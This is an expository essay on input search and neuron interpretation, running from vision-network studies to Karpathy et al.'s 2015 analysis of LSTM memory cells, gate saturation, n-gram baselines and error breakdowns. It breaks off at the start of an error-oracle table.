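# Finding what activates single neurons in language models, from Karpathy et al. 2015 to later NLP studies

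## Neurons and the search for their inputs in vision networks

Input search is a method for finding what a single neuron in an artificial neural network responds to. A researcher runs many inputs through a trained network, ranks them by how strongly each one activates the neuron, and looks for something the top-ranked inputs have in common. Computer vision researchers had described the method by 2009 and were using it on large image networks by 2013. From 2015 on, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began to study single neurons in language models this way as well. They had to adapt the method because text differs from images in ways that affect both the search and the interpretation of its results.

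A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each character or word that might come next. Developers train it on a dataset, in this case a large body of text, by adjusting its weights to improve its predictions. Between the input and the prediction, the network computes successive layers of intermediate numbers. A neuron, or unit, is one position in a layer, and its activation is the number computed there for a given input.

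Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a toy case in *Neuron Interpretation*. A neuron receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer below, multiplies them by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds up the products to get 0.666. The result then passes through a rectifier (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a negative sum from the same input, so its activation is zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input, so it makes sense to ask which inputs activate a given neuron most.

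The word "neuron" covers three different things in the language studies:

- **An LSTM memory cell.** This is the sense in Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one step at a time, and learned gates control what each cell stores, keeps and passes on. Their networks had between 64 and 512 cells per layer.
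- **A dimension of a layer's output.** Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, a paper in the proceedings of a 2019 conference, mean one entry in the vector that a network computes for each word. Their translation models had about 2,000 such entries.
- **A feed-forward hidden unit.** Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which came out in print in 2021, study the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Its feed-forward layers process each position separately through a wide hidden layer. Their model had 4,096 hidden units in each of 16 layers, 65,536 in all.

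These differences affect what a researcher can observe. A memory cell can hold a value over hundreds of characters, and because a gate controls what passes from the cell to the layer's output, the cell may hold information that the output does not show at that moment. A feed-forward hidden unit gets a newly computed value at every position. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, a rectifier also keeps that unit from going below zero. A memory cell can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so when its inputs are ranked by the cell's value, both the highest and the lowest are worth reading.

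### Searching a dataset or synthesising an input

Written as a procedure, input search has four steps:

1. Fix a neuron *i*.
2. Compute its activation *a*ᵢ(*x*) for every input *x* in a dataset *D*.
3. Sort the inputs by *a*ᵢ(*x*), highest first.
4. Show the top *k*.

The researcher chooses *D* and *k*, and both choices affect the result. A neuron that responds to something absent from *D* will still have a top *k*, made up of the inputs in *D* that activated it most. The procedure is also based on the assumption that the single neuron is the right thing to explain. Critics have disputed this, arguing that random combinations of neurons can look just as meaningful.

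In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues called searching for the inputs that most activate a neuron the simple option, but listed its drawbacks. Someone has to decide how many inputs to keep for each neuron and how to combine them into one description. Worse, only part of each input may contribute to the high activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking.

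They saw no need to restrict the search to a dataset at all. Let *h*ᵢⱼ(θ, *x*) be the activation of unit *i* in layer *j*, for a network with weights θ and an input *x*. The task is then to find

*x*⋆ = arg max *h*ᵢⱼ(θ, *x*), over all *x* with ‖*x*‖ = ρ.

The condition fixes the overall size of the input at ρ. Without it, the optimiser could often raise the activation just by making every pixel more extreme. Their method, which they named activation maximisation, starts from an image of random pixels. It computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction of change that raises the activation fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. After each step it rescales the image to the average size of the images in the dataset, and it stops when the activation hardly rises any more. Ten years later, the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature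 Visualization* (2019) stated the problem in nearly the same form.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on natural image patches of 12 by 12. They ran the procedure from nine random starting images, and most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the mathematics does not guarantee it. Some third-layer units produced shapes that looked like digits. The pattern found for one unit mostly did not activate the other units. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the procedure no longer settled on a single pattern, and they suspected that it had done so before only because the images were so simple.

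Synthesis has one clear advantage over search. *Feature Visualization*, an article on later versions of the technique, explains that optimisation separates what causes a neuron to activate from what merely occurs alongside the causes. If every boat in a dataset floats on water, the top images for a boat neuron and for a water neuron may be the same. However, a synthetic image may not resemble anything the network will ever process, so it is evidence about what could activate a neuron, whereas a ranked dataset is evidence about what does so in practice. Erhan and colleagues, for example, let pixel values leave the normal range because keeping them within it gave worse results.

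### Two vision studies from 2013

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) ran the search on a large scale in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. Their system, R-CNN, locates objects in photographs. It proposes about 2,000 candidate regions per image, stretches each to 227 by 227 pixels, and feeds it to a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across its whole input. To see what this network had learned, the researchers treated one unit at a time as an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million regions not used in training and sorted the regions from highest to lowest activation. They then removed any region that overlapped too much with a higher-scoring one, so that near-copies could not fill the list, and displayed the top 16.

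The units came from the output of the fifth and last convolutional layer, a grid of 6 by 6 positions with 256 values at each. That makes 9,216 units, but the positions share their filters, so the units compute only 256 different functions. (Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the whole map of one filter a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in that map.) Each unit depends on a window of at most 195 by 195 pixels, so Girshick and colleagues could draw a frame around exactly the part of the picture that could affect the unit.

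Some units responded most strongly to recognisable things, such as people or printed text, and others to red blobs or shiny reflections. One unit had both dog faces and arrays of dots among its top regions. Girshick and colleagues deliberately showed separate regions because averaging them would have hidden such differences. Researchers now call a unit with several unrelated kinds of input polysemantic, and this was an example from one of the first large searches. The main figure covers only six of the 256 units, which the researchers picked as representative. It also shows only the top 16 of 10 million regions for each unit, so it doesn't show what the unit does on the many inputs that activate it moderately.

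Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took up the problem of which part of an image makes a unit fire. They objected to synthesis that it needs careful initialisation and gives no information about a unit's invariances, meaning the range of variation that leaves its response unchanged. So they, too, started with a search. For each filter they found the nine strongest activations across the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Then they projected each activation back down to the pixels with what they called a deconvolutional network:

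1. Set every other activation in the layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling. On the way up, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Zeiler and Fergus recorded where each of these values had stood, and on the way down they put the signal back in that place.
3. Rectify the result, so that no negative values remain.
4. Apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, which in practice means flipping them vertically and horizontally.
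5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer below until the signal reaches the pixels.

The projection looks like a fragment of the original photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out. For one filter in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background of all of them. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have tried to name the objects in the foreground.

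However, the recorded positions come from the particular image, so the projection resembles that image partly by construction. Zeiler and Fergus therefore checked it independently by sliding a grey square over the image and measuring the filter's total activation at each position. Activation fell sharply when the square covered the structure that the projection had highlighted. They took this as validation of their other projections, though they show it for only three images. They made less of the result for a photograph of a car, where the strongest filter responded to lettering on the bodywork but the network's classification depended most on the wheel. The most active unit in a layer is therefore not necessarily the one that matters for the output, and ranking inputs by activation cannot show whether it is.

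They also followed single filters through training by tracking the strongest activation at successive stages. The picture sometimes changed abruptly because a different photograph had become the top-ranked example. This instability is one reason to look at nine or 16 examples rather than one.

Vision researchers later replaced the viewer's judgement with labels. Feucht and Bau describe a study from Bau's doctoral work that took the image areas where a filter's activation was in its top 1 percent and measured how much they overlapped with areas a second model had labelled as, for example, plane, head or fur. Setting a single "snow" unit to zero lowered the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. The language studies similarly moved from inspection by eye to labels and intervention.

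### What changes with text

Text is made of discrete characters, so it can't be changed gradually the way a pixel's brightness can. Karpathy and colleagues fed their network each character as a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, with one entry for each of the 87 different characters in *War and Peace* or the 101 in the Linux kernel's source code. Gradient ascent on such vectors drifts towards fractional mixtures of characters that no text contains, and turning these back into readable text takes extra steps. Searching through real text is therefore easier for language models.

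A neuron in a language model also has an activation at every position. Geva and colleagues give the example "I love dogs", which yields three activations for the same neuron, one each for "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". A filter in an image network also has a value at each of many positions, but each value depends on a window of known size. In the networks of Karpathy and colleagues, each output depends on every character so far. Dalvi and colleagues studied the encoder of a translation model, the half that reads the source sentence. It runs in both directions, so the vector for a word also depends on the words after it. These language models have no equivalent of the 195-by-195-pixel frame, so the researcher has to decide how much text to show a reader.

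The three studies displayed inputs in different ways. Karpathy and colleagues printed running text and coloured each character by the cell's value. This activation trace shows low values as well as high ones, but it covers only the printed passage and does not rank inputs. Dalvi and colleagues listed the ten words that activate a neuron most, without the sentences around them. The list is compact but hides any dependence on context. Geva and colleagues showed prefixes, which run from the start of a sentence to the position where the neuron fired. They split their text into sentences to make the annotators' work easier, so the prefixes cannot show whether a neuron depends on an earlier paragraph. Only the word lists and the prefixes come from an input search in the strict sense. Erhan and colleagues had noted that it is difficult to tell which part of an image activates a neuron, and this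 is, if anything, harder with a long prefix.

### The language studies and what they cite

Four studies are central to this work on language. Karpathy and colleagues looked for LSTM cells whose values track a recognisable feature of the text, such as an open quotation mark or the length of a line. Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict grammatical and semantic labels from activations and ranked neurons by the weight the classifier gave them. Geva and colleagues had annotators look for recurring patterns in the 25 training prefixes that most activate a feed-forward neuron. In 2022, Dai and colleagues scored how much individual feed-forward neurons contribute to a model's recall of particular facts, and then altered those neurons.

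The reference lists only partly support reading these as a single tradition that begins with the vision papers. Karpathy and colleagues do not cite Erhan and colleagues, Girshick and colleagues, or Zeiler and Fergus, although their title repeats that of Zeiler and Fergus with "Recurrent" in place of "Convolutional". The vision work they name as a heavy influence is Hoiem and colleagues' 2012 analysis of errors in object detection, which does not concern single units. They modeled their breakdown of prediction errors on it. Girshick and colleagues had used Hoiem's analysis tool on R-CNN. Karpathy and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Hermans and Schrauwen, on how character-level networks close parentheses, as the work closest to their own.

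Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei almost certainly knew about the vision method. Later lecture slides by Batra explain how to find the image patches that maximally activate a channel, and credit the explanation to Fei-Fei, Johnson and a third colleague. An unacknowledged influence is therefore plausible, but the slides can't establish it because they came later.

Dalvi and colleagues make the connection to vision explicit. They cite Zeiler and Fergus among the vision researchers who study individual units, and complain that NLP had mostly looked at whole vectors. They also cite Karpathy and colleagues, but only as an example of useful visualisation. Geva and colleagues name two precedents for describing a neuron by the examples that activate it most: Erhan and colleagues in vision, and a 2020 paper by Rethmeier and colleagues in NLP. They list Dalvi and colleagues among earlier work on what neurons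 do, but do not cite Karpathy and colleagues. Dai and colleagues build on Geva and colleagues' account of feed-forward layers.

The references therefore lead from Dai back to Karpathy through Geva and Dalvi, but they concern different things, and the ranking of inputs is not what connects them. Geva and colleagues cite work from 2009 for that method, not the 2015 paper. It is reasonable to begin the history of neuron reading in language models with Karpathy and colleagues, given what they did, but later readers supplied part of the connection between their paper and the work that followed.

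## LSTM cells read by eye in Karpathy et al. 2015

Karpathy and colleagues wanted to know whether an LSTM trained on ordinary text learns to remember things over long distances. They note that an LSTM can do this in principle, since it is easy to write weights by hand that make a cell track whether the text is inside quotation marks. But training improves the weights through many small, approximate steps, and on real text it might never reach such a solution. To their knowledge, nobody had yet shown such a cell in a network trained on real data. They presented the work in the workshop track of ICLR 2016, a machine learning conference. Besides reading single cells, they compared LSTMs with simpler models and analyzed errors.

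### Training on a novel and on source code

Karpathy et al. chose two texts at opposite extremes, the loosely structured *War and Peace* and the strictly structured source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The novel has 3,258,246 characters, almost all of them plain English. They shuffled the kernel's source files and joined them into one text of 6,206,996 characters. They did not use two standard datasets, one of them taken from Wikipedia, because both mix ordinary language with special markup. The networks trained on 80 percent of the novel or 90 percent of the code, which left about 300,000 characters of each text for validation and about 300,000 for the final test.

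The task was to predict the text one character at a time. In his May 2015 blog post, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy uses the word "hello" to show why this takes memory. After the first "l" the next character is another "l", and after the second it is "o". The current character is the same in both cases, so the network has to remember something about the earlier characters.

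The paper covers plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM), each with one, two or three layers and in four sizes. The one-layer LSTM had 64, 128, 256 or 512 cells, with about 1.3 million weights at the largest size. Karpathy and colleagues matched the other networks to it by number of weights, so the deeper ones had narrower layers. With 1.3 million weights, a two-layer LSTM would have roughly 310 cells per layer and a three-layer one roughly 240. The cells they display come from their best LSTM for each text, which, judging by the test results, had three layers for the novel and two for the kernel.

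Karpathy et al. unrolled each network for 100 steps during training. The training procedure takes a stretch of 100 characters, works backwards from the prediction errors to calculate how each earlier step in the stretch contributed to them, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The calculation stops at the start of the stretch, so if a quotation closes 150 characters after it opened, an error at the closing mark can't directly change how the network responds to the opening mark.

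### How a memory cell works

A plain recurrent network computes a new vector of activations *h*ₜ at each step *t* from the current input and the previous vector *h*ₜ₋₁. It overwrites the whole vector every time, which makes it hard to preserve anything for long. An LSTM also keeps a second vector, *c*ₜ, whose entries are the memory cells. Let *v*ₜ stand for everything that a layer receives at step *t*: the output of the layer below (or the character itself, in the lowest layer) and the layer's own previous output *h*ₜ₋₁. The layer then computes

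*i* = σ(*W*₁*v*ₜ), *f* = σ(*W*₂*v*ₜ), *o* = σ(*W*₃*v*ₜ), *g* = tanh(*W*₄*v*ₜ)

*c*ₜ = *f* ⊙ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i* ⊙ *g*

*h*ₜ = *o* ⊙ tanh(*c*ₜ)

*W*₁ to *W*₄ are the four blocks of one matrix of learned weights. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so every cell has its own values of *i*, *f*, *o* and *g*:

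- The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old content stays. Despite the name, 1 means keep everything and 0 means erase.
- The input gate *i* sets how much new content enters the cell.
- The new content itself is *g*, which can push the cell up or down. Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Lecture 7*, the slides of a Stanford course, label it "Gate gate (?)", since it has no settled name.
- The output gate *o* sets how much of the cell shows in *h*ₜ, which goes to the next layer and to the next step.

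Suppose a cell holds 0.8, and at the next character *f* is 0.95, *i* is 0.1, *g* is −0.5 and *o* is 0.2. The cell's new value is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.71. Its output is 0.2 × tanh(0.71), or about 0.12. The cell keeps most of its value, but little of it reaches the rest of the network at that character.

As Fei-Fei and colleagues point out, the cell keeps its content indefinitely if *f* is 1 and *i* is 0. During training, the error signal passing back along this route from *c*ₜ to *c*ₜ₋₁ is multiplied only by *f*, with no weight matrix in between, so it persists over more steps than in a plain recurrent network.

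The gates of an LSTM cell depend on *h*ₜ₋₁, the previous hidden state of its whole layer. A cell's value therefore depends on the other cells in the layer, even when it follows a pattern that is easy to name.

### The cells in the figure

Karpathy and colleagues coloured the characters in their activation traces by tanh(*c*), from red at −1 to blue at +1. This scale distinguishes cell values near zero from those far from zero, but it makes the most extreme values hard to tell apart. Cell values of 3 and 6 have tanh values of 0.995 and 0.99999, so they look the same on the page.

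The traces that Karpathy et al. describe follow five kinds of structure. They discuss using this information to place line breaks and to close quotation marks and brackets. The other entries in the last column are the obvious extension to code.

| What the cell follows | How its value behaves | What this could help to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the line | High at the start, then falls slowly until the next newline | The next line break |
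| Quotations | On inside quotation marks | The closing mark |
| Conditions of if-statements | On inside the parentheses after "if" | The closing parenthesis |
| Strings and comments in code | On inside either | The end of the string or comment |
| Indentation | Rises as a block of code is indented further | The white space at the start of a line |

The line-length cell is the easiest to reconstruct from the equations. In the *War and Peace* file a carriage return comes about every 70 characters, and an invented cell could count towards it as follows. At a newline the forget gate goes to 0, the input gate goes to 1 and *g* is close to 1, so the cell starts at 1 whatever it held before. At every other character the forget gate is 1 and the product of *i* and *g* is −1/70, for example with *i* at 0.1 and *g* at −1/7. After *k* characters the cell then holds

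*c* = 1 − *k*/70.

The cell's value is 0.5 halfway through the line and 0 after 70 characters. On the paper's colour scale, the text would fade from a fairly strong blue (tanh(1) is 0.76) to neutral, and a line that ran past 70 characters would turn faintly red. The network could use this to predict the line break by giving the carriage return a higher score as the cell's output falls. It would still need information from other cells about whether a word had just ended, because lines of prose break between words.

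A different mechanism would produce much the same picture. If the cell received no new content within a line and its forget gate stayed at 0.97, its value would shrink by 3 percent per character, to about 0.12 after 70 characters. It would also start high and decay slowly until the next newline. But it would be a worse counter, because it would drop by only 0.04 between the 60th and 70th characters, compared with 0.14 for the linear version. Readers cannot easily distinguish the two mechanisms by looking at shades of blue. The cell's own gate values would show which one it uses, but Karpathy and colleagues report gates only as statistics for whole layers.

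### A quotation of 230 characters

The quotation cell is the most direct evidence on whether training can produce long-range memory. In the example shown, it kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although the error signal in training travelled back at most 100. Karpathy and colleagues observed the same for comment blocks. So a cell can hold its state over more characters than the error signal travels back in training.

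Karpathy et al. suggest that such cells first develop on patterns shorter than 100 characters and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because an LSTM applies the same weights at every step. A rule like "keep this value until a closing mark arrives" does not depend on length, so a network that learns it from quotations of 60 characters can apply it to one of 230. They could have tested this hypothesis by saving copies of the network during training and measuring how long the cell held its state in each, or by training several networks with stretches of different lengths, but they report neither experiment.

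The network may also get more direct training over long distances than the figure of 100 suggests. Programmers often pass a network's state on from one training stretch to the next, even though the error signal stops at the boundary. A stretch that begins in the middle of a long quotation then starts with the cell already on. Errors within that stretch can teach the network to keep the value and use it at the closing mark, but not to switch the cell on at the opening mark, which lies in an earlier stretch. The network would have to learn that part from shorter quotations, as Karpathy and colleagues suppose.

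The cell might track the quotation marks or the wording of the speech inside them, since speech in a novel has more "I" and "you" and more questions than narration does. If the colour changes right at the marks, as the description of the cell suggests, the marks are the better explanation. A direct test would be to delete the opening mark from a passage and see whether the cell still switches on.

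### What the gate statistics add

The traces show only a few selected cells. To cover all of them, Karpathy and colleagues ran the networks on test text and recorded how often each gate was close to one of its limits, either left-saturated (below 0.1) or right-saturated (above 0.9). They drew each gate as a point in a scatter plot, with the fraction of time it was right-saturated as the first coordinate and the fraction it was left-saturated as the second. For example, a gate that is above 0.9 for 80 percent of the characters and below 0.1 for 15 percent is at (0.80, 0.15).

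Several forget gates were right-saturated (*f* close to 1) almost all the time. Karpathy and colleagues describe the cells with these gates as nearly perfect integrators, because the update becomes *c*ₜ ≈ *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i* ⊙ *g* and the cell adds up whatever comes in. They found no cell whose forget gate was always near 0. Such a cell would have no memory of its own and would react only to what the layer receives at the current step. They also found no cell whose output gate was consistently open or consistently shut, so every cell was visible to the rest of the network at some times and hidden at others.

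In the upper two layers of the LSTM, the gates were mostly near one limit or the other, almost like switches, but in the first layer they spent much of their time at intermediate values. Karpathy and colleagues call the first-layer result surprising and say they struggle to explain it, though it appeared in all their models.

They saw something similar in a three-layer GRU. A GRU has no separate memory cell and updates its output directly:

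*h*ₜ = (1 − *z*) ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *z* ⊙ *h̃*ₜ

Here *h̃*ₜ is a newly computed candidate, *z* is the update gate, and the gate *r* controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. In the first layer, *z* was rarely below 0.1 and *r* was almost never above 0.9. Karpathy et al. infer that the layer barely uses its previous state, but the thresholds support a weaker conclusion. An update gate at 0.5 is not saturated on either side, and it keeps half of the old state at each step. After five characters, 3 percent remains even if the candidate contributes nothing. This short memory could still matter for spelling.

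The same caution applies to long memory. A forget gate counts as right-saturated from 0.9 upwards, and within that narrow band the consequences differ enormously. Assume that a cell receives no new content and its forget gate stays constant. Then the share of the original value that remains after *n* characters is *f* to the power *n*:

| Forget gate | Characters until half is left | Share left after 100 | Share left after 230 |
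|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.00003 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

A cell would need a forget gate of about 0.997 to keep half of its value through the 230-character quotation. A gate that stays just above 0.9 falls into the same category, but the cell loses half of its content within seven characters. The published statistics therefore show that some gates stay within the range where long memory is possible, but not how long any particular cell retains its content.

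The share of time a gate spends saturated can also mislead. In the invented line-length cell, the forget gate is at 1 for 69 of every 70 characters and at 0 for the other. The cell would appear among the integrators in the plot because its forget gate is right-saturated almost 99 percent of the time, yet it erases everything once per line.

A long stretch of blue in a trace also does not prove that the cell itself stores the information. With *f* at 0.9, *i* at 0.1 and *g* close to 1, a cell that stands at 1 stays there because new content replaces what the forget gate removes, but something must keep *g* high at every step. In the middle of a quotation, the current character usually does not indicate that a quotation is open, so that information would have to come from other cells. The trace of such a cell could look exactly like the trace of a cell that stores the quotation state by itself.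 To distinguish the two, a researcher would need the forget and input gate values of the quotation cell over those 230 characters, and the paper does not match any displayed cell to a point in the scatter plots.

### The blog post and its 5 percent

Many readers know these cells from the blog post, which appeared on 21 May 2015. Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* that it went viral. The blog post has more examples than the paper and displays them differently.

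For four of the examples, Karpathy used an LSTM trained on 96 megabytes of raw Wikipedia text and displayed held-out passages. He coloured each character by the cell's hidden state *h*, from blue for low to green for high, and printed the network's five most probable next characters underneath. The hidden state is the cell's value after the output gate, whereas the paper shows tanh(*c*), the value before that gate. A display of *h* can therefore make a cell seem to have lost information that it still stores but no longer outputs. However, *h* is the value that the rest of the network receives.

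The four neurons behave as follows:

- One is high inside web addresses and low outside them.
- One is high inside double square brackets, which mark links in Wikipedia's source text. It switches on only after the second opening bracket. Karpathy infers that a different neuron probably counts the brackets.
- One changes roughly in a straight line from the opening of such a link to its end. He suggests, with a "perhaps?", that the network uses it to judge how far into the link it is.
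- One drops sharply after the first "w" of "www", possibly to keep count of the letters.

Karpathy introduces the display as showing "a randomly chosen neuron", but then says that he picked these four because he found them interesting or interpretable, and that many others are not. He also calls some of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", since the network spreads its information over many neurons.

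Karpathy then switches to a more compact display, with only the text and the colours of one cell, and estimates that about 5 percent of the cells have learned something interesting and interpretable, while a large portion do nothing he could interpret. In a network with three layers of 512 cells, the size he used for Shakespeare, that would be about 77 cells out of 1,536. He does not say how many cells he looked at, in which networks, or what a cell had to do to qualify, so a second reader could easily arrive at 2 percent or 15. The figure is best treated as an experienced researcher's impression that such cells are a small minority.

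The paper omits the estimate and claims only that multiple interpretable cells exist. A handful of good examples can be enough to support that claim. The way Karpathy and colleagues selected their examples would be a serious problem for a claim about the typical cell, but it is much less of a problem here. Someone who looks through hundreds of cells may still find patterns that arose by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a cell that tracks one quotation for 230 characters, but a more realistic one for a cell that reacts to something vague in a short passage.

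### Activation traces and input search

Slides from the University of Edinburgh summarise the method as looking at a specific neuron and tracking its activation across a text. The Stanford slides present the same cells under the heading "Searching for interpretable cells". Karpathy and colleagues searched among neurons for ones whose behaviour on a passage made sense to a reader, and they report no ranking of inputs. In the vision studies, Girshick and colleagues instead took one neuron at a time and searched among inputs.

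For some cells, ranking characters by the cell's value would have been misleading. If a researcher ranked all the test characters by the value of the line-length cell, the top of the list would consist of characters at the start of lines, and the natural label would be "beginning of a line". The list would not show the slow decline that makes the cell a counter. A trace makes the decline easy to see because it keeps the values in the order of the text.

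A ranking would have helped more with the quotation cell. The printed passages cover a tiny part of the 300,000 test characters, and the cell may well be active elsewhere, such as in letters or passages in French. But a memory cell changes slowly, so the 25 highest values could all come from neighbouring characters in a single quotation. The search would therefore need a minimum distance between examples. Girshick and colleagues removed overlapping image regions for the same reason.

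Karpathy and colleagues also did not test their labels on text they had not used to choose them. This would have been easy for quotations, because a short program can mark every character of the novel as inside or outside quotation marks. They could have picked the cell and an activation threshold on one part of the text, then counted how often the thresholded activation matched the program's marks on another part. The score needs a baseline, because if 70 percent of the characters lie outside quotations, a cell that is always off matches 70 percent of the time. The test would have given the label "quotation cell" an error rate, which the coloured text cannot provide.

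Finally, Karpathy et al. did not ablate any cell. In the blog post, Karpathy writes that one cell gradually tuned itself to detect quotations because this helps the network with its task. They could have tested this by setting the cell to zero within a quotation and checking whether the probability of the closing mark changed. If it stayed the same, the network might have a second copy of the information in other cells, or it might not use this cell for closing marks. Karpathy et al. do show that the LSTM predicts carriage returns better than a model limited to the last 20 characters, and they remark that the line-length cell seems well suited to this task. But the comparison measures the whole network, so the result would be the same if a different group of cells did the counting. Other researchers later removed individual LSTM units and measured the effect.

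## Prediction tests of long-range memory in Karpathy et al. 2015

If an LSTM retains information over hundreds of characters, it should predict some characters better than a model given only the last few. Karpathy and colleagues tested this by comparing their networks with models limited to the previous *n* characters, where *n* is fixed. The comparison covers all the test text, unlike the coloured traces.

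### Baselines with a fixed window

The simpler baseline is an n-gram model, which estimates the probability of each next character by counting how often that character followed the same *n* characters in the training text. The "20-gram model" in the paper uses 20 preceding characters. If a long string is rare or missing in the training text, the model falls back on shorter strings using a standard technique called Kneser-Ney smoothing. The second baseline is a neural network with one hidden layer, which takes the last *n* characters as input.

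The score is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the character that came next. A lower score means better predictions.

| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram, 1 preceding character | 2.399 | 2.702 |
| n-gram, 5 preceding characters | 1.232 | 1.097 |
| n-gram, 9 preceding characters | 1.194 | 0.933 |
| n-gram, 20 preceding characters | 1.195 | 0.889 |
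| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

A loss of *L* means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct characters is *e*⁻ᴸ. The best LSTM therefore raised this mean from 30 to 34 percent on the novel and from 41 to 43 percent on the kernel. The GRU did slightly better on both texts, but its loss on the novel was only 0.005 lower. That is hardly larger than the sampling error, which Karpathy and colleagues report as a standard deviation of up to 0.004.

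On the Linux kernel source code, the 20-gram model beat every LSTM below the largest size and the single-layer LSTM at the largest size, even though LSTMs can carry information over any distance.

The LSTM's lower loss may come from using information more than 20 characters back, or from making better use of the last 20. An n-gram model treats every string as a separate case, whereas a neural network can apply what it learned from one string to similar ones. On the novel, the n-gram model stopped improving at seven characters, probably because longer strings rarely recur in 2.6 million characters of training text. The neural baseline could have helped separate the two explanations, but it overfitted, with its loss on the kernel rising from 1.256 with five characters to 1.376 with six. Karpathy and colleagues call the overall comparison "weak evidence" that the LSTM uses longer context, partly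 because Kneser-Ney smoothing was designed for words.

### The characters that the LSTM predicts better

For each character in the vocabulary, Karpathy and colleagues computed the mean probability that the LSTM and the 20-gram model each gave it when it was the correct next character. They then listed the ten characters on which each model most outperformed the other. On the Linux kernel, the LSTM's ten include the space, the tab, the semicolon and several kinds of bracket, all of which structure C code. The 20-gram model's ten are capital letters, digits and a lower-case "j".

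On the novel, the LSTM's largest advantage over the 20-gram model was in predicting the carriage return, which comes about every 70 characters. A 20-character window shows whether a word has just ended, but usually not how far along the line the text is. A line has around 13 words, so the 20-gram model can do little better than give the carriage return a probability of 8 percent (1 in 13) after each word. A model that tracks the position can give it a probability close to zero early in the line and a much higher one near the end. Such a model should also predict spaces better, because either a space or a carriage return can follow a word. The LSTM's second-largest advantage was on the space, and its third-largest was on the quotation mark.

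The rest of that list fits the explanation less well, because it includes "7", "8", "d" and "k", which don't obviously require long memory to predict. Digits are rare in a novel, so their averages may come from very few cases. The measure also ignores false alarms, so a model that gave carriage returns a high probability everywhere would do well on it.

### Closing braces

In C code, a closing brace can follow its opening brace by tens or hundreds of characters. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces in the kernel test text by this distance, up to 400 characters. For each group, they plotted the difference between the mean probabilities that the LSTM and the 20-gram model gave to the closing brace.

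The LSTM outperformed the 20-gram model in every group. Its lead grew with distance up to about 60 characters and then stayed roughly constant. In the shortest blocks, the opening brace lies within the 20-gram model's window, so longer memory can't explain the lead there. The increase in the lead as blocks lengthen to about 60 characters is better evidence of memory.

Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may have trouble keeping track of braces more than 60 characters back, but the plateau does not require this explanation. The opening brace is outside the 20-gram model's context at both 60 and 300 characters. If the LSTM lost track of distant braces, its lead should shrink with distance, unless the 20-gram model's predictions got worse too. A constant lead could just as well mean that the LSTM handles 300 characters about as well as 60. Plotting the two models' probabilities separately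 would help decide between these explanations, but the paper shows only the difference.

It is also unclear whether the LSTM remembers the opening brace. Kernel programmers indent their code, so a closing brace usually comes after a line that starts with one more tab than the brace's own line. The LSTM could therefore predict the closing brace from the previous line's indentation, perhaps 40 characters back, even if the block began 300 characters ago. Deleting the opening brace from the test text while keeping the indentation would separate the two cues.

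The results for braces and carriage returns are good evidence that the network uses context from more than 20 characters back, which the activation traces could not establish. But Karpathy and colleagues did not ablate any cells, so the results do not link the gain in prediction to any cell they named.

Karpathy et al. also studied how the use of context develops during training. Over the first three passes through the data, they compared a three-layer LSTM's predictions with those of fully trained neural baselines that had windows of one to four characters. They measured the difference with symmetric KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. The LSTM was first closest to the one-character baseline, then to the two-, three- and four-character baselines in turn. They conclude that it "grows" its competence from short to longer dependencies. This is consistent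 with their idea that the quotation cell first developed on short quotations, but the comparison stops at four characters, which is shorter than most words. The LSTM's loss was also falling throughout, so some of the growing similarity to better baselines would have occurred anyway.

### Errors removed one category at a time

For the novel, Karpathy and colleagues sorted the LSTM's errors by likely cause. They counted an error whenever the model gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. This is strict, since a probability of 0.45 counts as an error even when every other character is below 0.1. The best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on 330,000 test characters, or 42 percent.

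They then applied a sequence of "oracles", each of which removes all the errors that one possible improvement might fix under optimistic assumptions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the last row gives the errors that remain after all the oracles.

| Oracle, in order of use | Errors it removes | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
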